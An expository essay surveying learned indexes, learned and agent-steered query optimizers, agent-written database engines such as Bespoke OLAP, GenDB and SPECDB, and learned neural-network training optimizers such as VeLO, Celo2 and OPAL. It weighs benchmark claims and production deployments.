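In May 2026, Vashisth and Kemme wrote in *A Pragmatic Approach to Learned Indexing in RocksDB* that learned indexes "are not yet used in production systems". They suspected that one reason was that no learned index handled concurrent updates and disk storage as well as a B-tree does. Many prototypes were also complicated and hard to maintain. They therefore tried to fit existing learned indexes into RocksDB, an LSM-tree database that Meta, Uber and Netflix use, while changing as little else as possible. The result, MountDB, uses ALEX+ for the memtable and a version of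 the PGM-index for the files.

At first, ALEX+ had no speed advantage over RocksDB's own memtable structure at the typical memtable size of 64 MB, although with 1 GB it absorbed writes up to about three times as fast. The database filled and replaced a 64 MB memtable about every 0.4 seconds. Each new ALEX+ index had to adapt to the keys from scratch, which took roughly three times that long, so the database discarded it before it became fast.

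MountDB avoids this cold start by giving each new memtable the layout of an earlier one, with its models and gaps already in place. It renews the layout every ten flushes in case the data have changed. In a test that inserted 100 million keys from six datasets in turn, MountDB took 98 seconds with this reuse and 146 seconds without it. RocksDB took 161 seconds.

For the files on disk, MountDB fits the PGM-index only to the first key of each block and limits the error to one block. It then reads the predicted block and its two neighbours in a single request. The designers cut the maximum block size to a third of its previous size to keep that request from growing.

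MountDB reached up to 1.5 times the write throughput and 2.1 times the read throughput of two earlier learned designs, DobLIX and TridentKV. Both headline figures come from tests with the smallest records, which had 16-byte values. With 100-byte values, writes were at most 1.3 times as fast. On read-only workloads, MountDB reached up to 1.29 times the throughput of DobLIX and 1.77 times that of RocksDB. When nearly every read had to go to disk, all the systems performed about the same. Shrinking the index can't save much space either, because RocksDB's ordinary index takes up only 0.45% of a file, compared with 0.26% for MountDB's.

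### What has reached users

Manticore Search, a text search database, uses a learned index called the PGM-index in its columnar storage library for secondary indexes, which find records by fields other than the main key. Its manual lists these indexes as on by default for all numeric and string fields, so the claim that no production system uses learned indexes is slightly too strong. Outside databases, LISA, a 2019 project with Kraska among its authors, applied learned indexes to searching DNA sequences, but it is a research prototype and not evidence of routine use. These examples are few compared with the more than 50 variants that Kraska had counted by 2021.

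In 2026 RocksDB added interpolation search as an option for finding keys in an index block, where it normally uses binary search. Interpolation search exploits patterns in the keys without a trained model, and Neumann had recommended it for ordinary B-tree pages in 2017. In a block with the keys 0 to 1,023, binary search needs about ten steps to find 900, and interpolation needs one. But when keys are very unevenly spaced, interpolation can check almost every entry.

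When RocksDB writes a file, it measures the gaps between neighbouring keys in each index block and divides their standard deviation by their mean. Gaps of 9, 10 and 11 give a ratio of about 0.1, while gaps of 1, 1 and 28 give a ratio above 1. If the ratio is below a threshold, such as 0.2, RocksDB marks the block as evenly spaced and later searches it by interpolation. It uses binary search for the other blocks.

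In RocksDB's benchmark, which used roughly evenly spread keys, reads per second rose from 335,749 to 366,832, a gain of about 9%. The test for evenness took about 0.08% of the processor time spent on writing. The developers plan to turn the feature on by default after a few more releases. The change is incompatible with versions before 11.0.0, which treat a marked block as corrupt.

Interpolation captures part of the benefit of knowing the data, and engineers can check it by reading a formula.

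### Fitting the whole system to its data

By 2021, Kraska described the goal more broadly as "instance-optimized" systems, which adjust themselves to their data and workload without an administrator. He suggested that engineers who built a database only for Walmart's online shop on Black Friday would design it very differently from a general-purpose one. But building a database takes hundreds of engineers, so nobody can afford to write a new one for every customer.

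Kraska distinguished automatic tuning of a system's existing settings from components, such as learned indexes, that have a model built into them. He wrote that such optimisation often doesn't need machine learning. He also thought that a model could entirely replace an algorithm only for some restricted problems, mostly where the original was already a heuristic without strict guarantees. This claim is narrower than the one many readers took from the 2017 paper.

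Language models have since offered another way to avoid the cost of custom engineering, which is to have agents write the custom database. Unlike a learned index, the agents act, in that they propose code, run it, measure the result and revise it. They produce ordinary code that contains no trained model.

In *Bespoke OLAP*, Wehrstein, Eckmann and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes a database engine for one analytical workload. The user supplies the data and the query templates, which are fixed queries with changeable values such as dates. The system's agent studies the data and plans how to store them, then writes a C++ function for each template and compares the results with those of DuckDB, a widely used analytical database. It starts optimising for speed only after the answers match, and it keeps checking correctness as it optimises.

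On one thread, the generated engines ran the TPC-H benchmark 11 times as fast as DuckDB and the CEB benchmark 45 times as fast. They ran the same benchmarks 7 and 10 times as fast, respectively, as Umbra, a research system that compiles each query to machine code. Generation took between minutes and a few hours and cost a few dollars. The engines work only in memory, and queries outside the agreed set must run on a slower general-purpose system. DuckDB must handle any query, so the comparison mainly measures the value of knowing the queries in advance.

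In *Demonstrating GenDB*, Lao and Trummer (2026) divided similar work among five agents, which analyse the workload, design the storage, plan the queries, write the code and improve it. On five TPC-H queries, GenDB's programs took 249 milliseconds in total, compared with 596 for DuckDB. Language models have probably seen TPC-H solutions in training, so the researchers also made a new benchmark from rarely used data, on which GenDB was 3.8 times as fast as DuckDB. The agents cut one query's time from 593 to 27 milliseconds, mainly by replacing a mostly empty 1 GB array with a compact structure.

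Generating the code cost $14 and took 91 minutes for TPC-H, and $23 and 140 minutes for the new benchmark. That makes sense only for queries that run very often, but such queries are common. In half of the clusters on Amazon's Redshift service, 80% of queries exactly repeat earlier ones. Lao and Trummer check the programs against a conventional database with many query values and test databases, but acknowledge that passing these tests doesn't prove that a program will be right on all data.

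Both systems leave out much of what makes a database hard to build, such as crash recovery and control of simultaneous changes. Lou, Li and colleagues (2026) took on those parts too in *SPECDB*. They divided nine existing databases into modules and recorded how each database implements them and which choices depend on one another. Agents pick a proven design for each module and reimplement it, then test and repair the assembled system. The agents can consult the original databases' source code as they work.

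The resulting database has 23,779 lines of Rust, all written by agents, about 2.9% of the size of PostgreSQL's server code. It ran TPC-C, a standard benchmark for order processing, for an hour without errors. It processed 130 orders per minute, compared with 128 for PostgreSQL and 127 for MySQL. These results probably don't show much about which is faster, because TPC-C makes simulated users pause between transactions. The pauses limit throughput to about 12.9 orders per minute for each simulated warehouse, or 129 for the ten in this test. All three databases were apparently keeping up with the users, so comparing their speeds would require a heavier load.

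## Learned optimizers for queries and for neural networks

The word "optimizer" refers to two unrelated kinds of program. A query optimizer decides how a database will carry out a query, and a training optimizer decides how to change a neural network's weights after each batch of training data. Learning by trial and error suits both better than it suits an index, because nobody knows exactly how long a query plan takes until a database runs it, or how good an update rule is until someone trains a network with it.

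### What a query optimizer estimates

A query in SQL, the standard database language, describes the result a user wants but not how to compute it. If a query combines tables of films, actors and companies, the database can match films with actors first or films with companies first. It can match rows by looping through one table for every row of another, or by building a hash table. The number of possible orders can grow as fast as the factorial of the number of tables, which is 479 million for 12 tables. At 12 tables, PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, stops using exhaustive search.

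To compare plans, the optimizer estimates how many rows each step will produce, uses a hand-written formula to convert those numbers into an estimate of the work required, and looks for the plan that requires the least. Most of the errors start with the row counts. Suppose 10% of a million cars are Toyotas and 2% are Corollas. An optimizer that treats the two conditions as independent multiplies the shares and estimates 2,000 Toyota Corollas. But every Corolla is a Toyota, so there are 20,000. An underestimate like this can lead the optimizer to choose a loop that will be very slow.

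*Query Optimization in the Wild* (Tian, 2025) lists several outdated assumptions, including independence and the assumption that queries run one at a time. It also cites a study by Leis and colleagues in which every database tested routinely made such large errors in its row counts that improving the cost formula hardly mattered.

### Neo and Bao

Marcus, Negi and colleagues (2019), again including Kraska, tried to replace the whole optimizer with *Neo*. Neo builds a plan piece by piece. A neural network takes the query and an unfinished plan and predicts how long the finished plan will take to run, and a search procedure extends the plans with the shortest predicted times. The database runs the chosen plan, and Neo adds the measured time to its training data.

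Neo first trained on plans from PostgreSQL's optimizer, because learning from nothing could take millions of queries, many of them with terrible plans. Its designers compared this to AlphaGo's initial training on human games. After training, Neo matched and sometimes beat the optimizers of Oracle and Microsoft on those companies' own databases. But it handled only certain kinds of query, and what it learned on one database didn't carry over to another. It also relied on hand-written rules to keep the results correct.

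A year later, much of the same team wrote that attempts to replace the optimizer "may have thrown the baby out with the bathwater". Learned optimizers needed too much training, performed badly when the data changed, and occasionally picked a plan 100 times slower than the conventional one. *Bao* (Marcus, Negi and colleagues, 2020) kept the existing optimizer and learned only which hints to give it, where a hint is a setting such as "don't use loop joins". Turning off loop joins made one benchmark query three times as fast and another almost 50 times slower, so no fixed setting suits both.

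For each query, Bao has the conventional optimizer produce a plan under each of 48 combinations of hints. A neural network predicts each plan's running time, and Bao runs the plan predicted to be fastest. Bao also varies the network's parameters at random between rounds of training so that it sometimes tries plans it would otherwise ignore. After about an hour of training, it beat both PostgreSQL and a commercial database in the team's tests. Every plan Bao can choose comes from a conventional optimizer, and *Low Rank Learning for Offline Query Optimization* (2025) cites this as a reason to expect reasonable plans.

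### PostgreSQL holds up

In *Is Your Learned Query Optimizer Behaving As You Expect?*, Lehmann, Sulimov and Stockinger (2023) tested Neo, Bao and three other learned optimizers under the same conditions. They suspected that the usual tests were too easy. The 113 queries of the Join Order Benchmark are variations on 33 templates, and variations of one template use the same tables and joins. If some are in the training set and others in the test set, a model can do well by reusing a join order it has already seen. The hardest of their three test designs kept all variations of a template together, in either the training set or the test set. They also gave PostgreSQL sensible memory settings and counted the time each model spent choosing a plan.

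PostgreSQL was generally the fastest. On the easiest test design, PostgreSQL, Bao and an optimizer called HybridQO all executed the test queries in about 30 seconds, but Bao took 8.5 seconds longer to plan them. Neo took 93 seconds in total, and Balsa, a successor to Neo, took 134. LEON took 9.6 hours to choose its plans, which then ran in 58 seconds. On the hardest design, HybridQO kept pace with PostgreSQL in all three trials, and Bao did so in one. HybridQO also beat PostgreSQL on the easiest design for a second benchmark.

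Both learned optimizers that came close use hints to get their plans from PostgreSQL, so the results support the case for steering an existing optimizer. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Neo and Bao. Neo's code isn't public, so the team used another group's version, which Neo's designers had approved. Bao was trained on far fewer queries than the 2,500 its designers had used.

Researchers have since adopted the harder test. Lehmann's group built its own learned optimizer, and *GenJoin* (2024) reports that it finished the queries 49 seconds faster than PostgreSQL when the training and test queries came from different templates, while HybridQO was 25 seconds slower. This result shows that a learned optimizer can beat PostgreSQL on unfamiliar templates, although its designers also ran the test. *RELOAD* (2026) describes another new optimizer and uses the same strict separation.

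### One rule at a time at Microsoft

Microsoft has put a system derived from Bao into production. *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues, 2022) describes QO-Advisor, which steers the optimizer of SCOPE, the company's internal system for very large data-processing jobs. SCOPE's optimizer has 256 rules that can each be turned on or off, giving 2²⁵⁶ combinations, compared with Bao's 48. More than 60% of SCOPE jobs recur with new data, so the team can work out hints in advance.

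QO-Advisor runs once a day on records of past jobs. For each recurring job, a learned model proposes switching a single rule on or off. The optimizer recompiles the job with that change, and the system drops the proposal if the estimated cost goes up. QO-Advisor then test-runs some of the remaining jobs, and a linear regression predicts from the results whether the saving will last. The system applies only the proposals that pass, starting the next time the job runs.

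The test runs were necessary because over 40% of the jobs whose estimated cost had fallen sharply ran slower. The learned model still helped narrow the search. The rules it picked lowered the estimated cost of 34.5% of jobs, compared with 10.6% for rules picked at random.

Microsoft turned QO-Advisor on by default for one SCOPE workload in November 2021. In pre-launch tests on 70 jobs, it cut total processing and input/output time by 14.3% and total running time by 8.9%. About a fifth of the jobs became slower, one by roughly 45%. The team expected only about 5% of the distinct jobs in a workload to receive a hint, so the reductions across the whole workload were probably much smaller.

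In Branwen's terms, QO-Advisor is a modest agent, since it tries actions, measures the results and applies its choices without human approval. But its engineers gave it less freedom than the research prototypes had. They limited it to one rule change per job, so that people could understand and reverse a change that caused trouble. They feared that slowdowns in even 1% of jobs would overwhelm the staff who handle complaints. They planned to allow several changes per job later, once the product teams trusted the system.

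Amazon's Redshift uses learning more widely, but to schedule queries. *Auto-WLM* (Saxena et al., 2023) reports that learned predictions of running time and memory help determine when each query on the service runs and how many others run beside it, while the query optimizer still picks the plan.

Tian, who works at Microsoft, wrote in 2025 that companies remained hesitant to deploy learned query optimizers because their engineers need to explain and debug a system's choices and worry about slowdowns when the workload changes. Tian calls adding learning to an existing optimizer the "pacemaker approach" and replacing the optimizer a "heart transplant". The deployments Tian lists take the pacemaker approach. Microsoft's SQL Server, for instance, compares its estimated row counts with the real ones and adjusts its assumption of independence the next time the same query arrives. Google's BigQuery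 uses records of earlier runs to improve later plans. Language models were still too slow and unpredictable to use in the core of production optimizers.

### What a learned training optimizer replaces

During training, a program calculates the gradient of the loss for each weight in a neural network. The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the network's error would rise if that weight increased. AdamW, long the standard optimizer for language models, turns gradients into new weights with a formula that people designed:

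w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε) − η · λ · w

Here w is a weight, m is a running average of its recent gradients, and v is a running average of their squares. The learning rate η sets the step size, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The last term, weight decay, shrinks every weight slightly. If a weight's gradient stays the same for many steps, m / √v is close to 1 in size and the weight moves by about η per step, whether the gradient is 0.001 or 1,000. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m is close to zero and the weight barely moves.

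A learned optimizer puts a small neural network in place of the fraction. For each weight, the network receives the gradient, the weight itself, m, v and various combinations of these. In the designs that Janson, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *PyLO*, implemented, it returns two numbers, and the change in the weight is

direction × e^(0.01 × magnitude) × 0.01

People therefore still choose the inputs, including AdamW's two averages, and how to combine the outputs. Training sets the computation in between, using two loops. The inner loop uses the optimizer to train a small network, and the outer loop adjusts the optimizer's own weights so that the small network's loss falls faster or further.

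### From VeLO to Celo2

In 2016, Andrychowicz and co-authors trained recurrent networks to produce weight updates. Branwen's essay cites their work under "Actions Internal to Training", among systems that choose their own learning steps. In 2022, a team at Google scaled up the idea with VeLO, which they trained on thousands of tasks. Training took 4,000 TPU-months, or more than 300 years on one of Google's AI chips. That is about ten times the computation used for GPT-3, according to *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026).

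Without any tuning, VeLO beat a well-tuned relative of AdamW on many tasks, but a 2023 re-evaluation questioned whether that result justified the compute used to train it. Moudgil and colleagues write that VeLO's advantage did not extend to models above 600 million parameters, and most current language models are larger. Janson and colleagues called VeLO the best publicly available learned optimizer, but also "seldom used".

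They blamed this partly on the software. VeLO was written for JAX, while most researchers use PyTorch, and running a small network for every weight is slow. PyLO, their PyTorch library, does the calculation in far fewer GPU operations. On ViT-B/16, a standard image model, it raised training speed from 50 to 191 images per second with VeLO, and from 39 to 206 with a simpler learned optimizer. The baselines were unoptimised versions of the same optimizers, so these results show that PyLO makes learned optimizers faster to run, not that they beat AdamW. The team also found that adding ordinary weight decay and a hand-written learning-rate schedule sometimes improved the learned optimizers substantially.

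Celo2, a learned optimizer from February 2026, took 4.5 GPU-hours to train on four simple image-classification tasks with 8-by-8-pixel images. Moudgil and colleagues used it to train language models with 30 million, 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters, the largest a million times the size of its training tasks. Training stayed stable at every size. The paper states in one place that Celo2 outperformed AdamW and VeLO on these models and in another that it was competitive with them. On an image model, Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. In Atari games, it matched AdamW, while VeLO stalled at much lower scores.

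Part of Celo2's recipe was to learn less than VeLO, which sets its own step sizes. Users of Celo2 choose the learning rate and its schedule. Celo2's final update has the same form as AdamW's, with the network's output in place of the fraction.

Celo2 also borrows a step from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer from 2024. Muon treats the updates for a layer's weights as a matrix, which usually changes the layer strongly in a few directions and weakly in the rest. It then uses a short series of matrix multiplications, the Newton–Schulz iteration, to make the strengths nearly equal, so that the weak directions count for more. Celo2 applies this step to its network's output, and uses AdamW for some of the weights instead. Celo2 could train the 124-million-parameter model without either addition, but both improved the results. The full version was competitive with Muon.

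Comparisons like these depend heavily on how well people tune the baseline. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2026), Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned eleven optimizers with equal care. Changing only the learning rate in a popular AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast, a gain as large as those reported for many new optimizers. Against well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast for models with 100 million parameters and 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Moudgil and colleagues tried seven learning rates for AdamW. But they trained their largest model on half the usual amount of text for its size, and Wen's team found that the ranking of optimizers can change with the amount of text.

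### Which optimizers train large models

Wen and colleagues wrote that few developers of large models had adopted the new optimizers. They named one notable exception, the Chinese company Moonshot, which used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2. So Muon, the main challenger to AdamW in large-scale training, is also a formula that people wrote.

In 2023 an automated search through possible update rules produced Lion, which uses only the sign of an averaged gradient and needs less memory than AdamW. Lion contains no trained network, and anyone can read the rule and code it by hand. Adopting it would therefore replace the person who invents the formula, but the software would still use a formula in the same place. Wen's team counts Lion among the widely adopted baselines, but found it about as fast as AdamW after tuning.

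AI agents now write optimizer code during training. In *Reactive Optimizers*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026) let Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite two programs at any time, one that measures training progress and one that updates the weights. Their system, OPAL, improved a small Amharic language model from 83.48 to 81.11 bits per sentence, where lower is better. A conventional search over learning rates reached 80.89 but required several full training runs. OPAL reached 80.73 when it started from that result.

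In another test, the researchers inserted four stretches of random images and labels into the training data without telling the agent. The first two cut accuracy by 50 and 66 percentage points. The agent then wrote a filter that held back suspicious batches. Accuracy fell by 12 points in the third stretch and not at all in the fourth, while the comparison optimizers still lost at least 28 points each time.

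The agent's roughly 100 decisions in one image-generation run cost $6.42, compared with about $510 for the graphics chips. Bai and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once, and OPAL can't yet handle models split across many machines, as the largest ones are. OPAL is much closer than Celo2 to what Branwen had in mind, because it decides what to measure, tests its guesses and changes its plan.

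### Chollet's forecast

Branwen's essay also quotes a forecast by François Chollet, the creator of the Keras machine-learning library. In January 2019 Chollet suspected that within ten years all the training and architecture tricks published since 2015 would be "entirely superseded by automated search techniques".

With about two years left, many of those tricks are still in daily use. AdamW dates from 2017, as does the transformer, the architecture of the language models in all these tests. AdamW has lost some ground, mainly to Muon, which came from people rather than a search. OPAL is the best evidence for Chollet, because an agent did the work of an expert who tunes a training run. Yet in many of its runs the agent simply switched from AdamW to Muon for most of the weights. To handle mislabelled images, it relied partly on averaging the network's weights over time, a trick from 2018.
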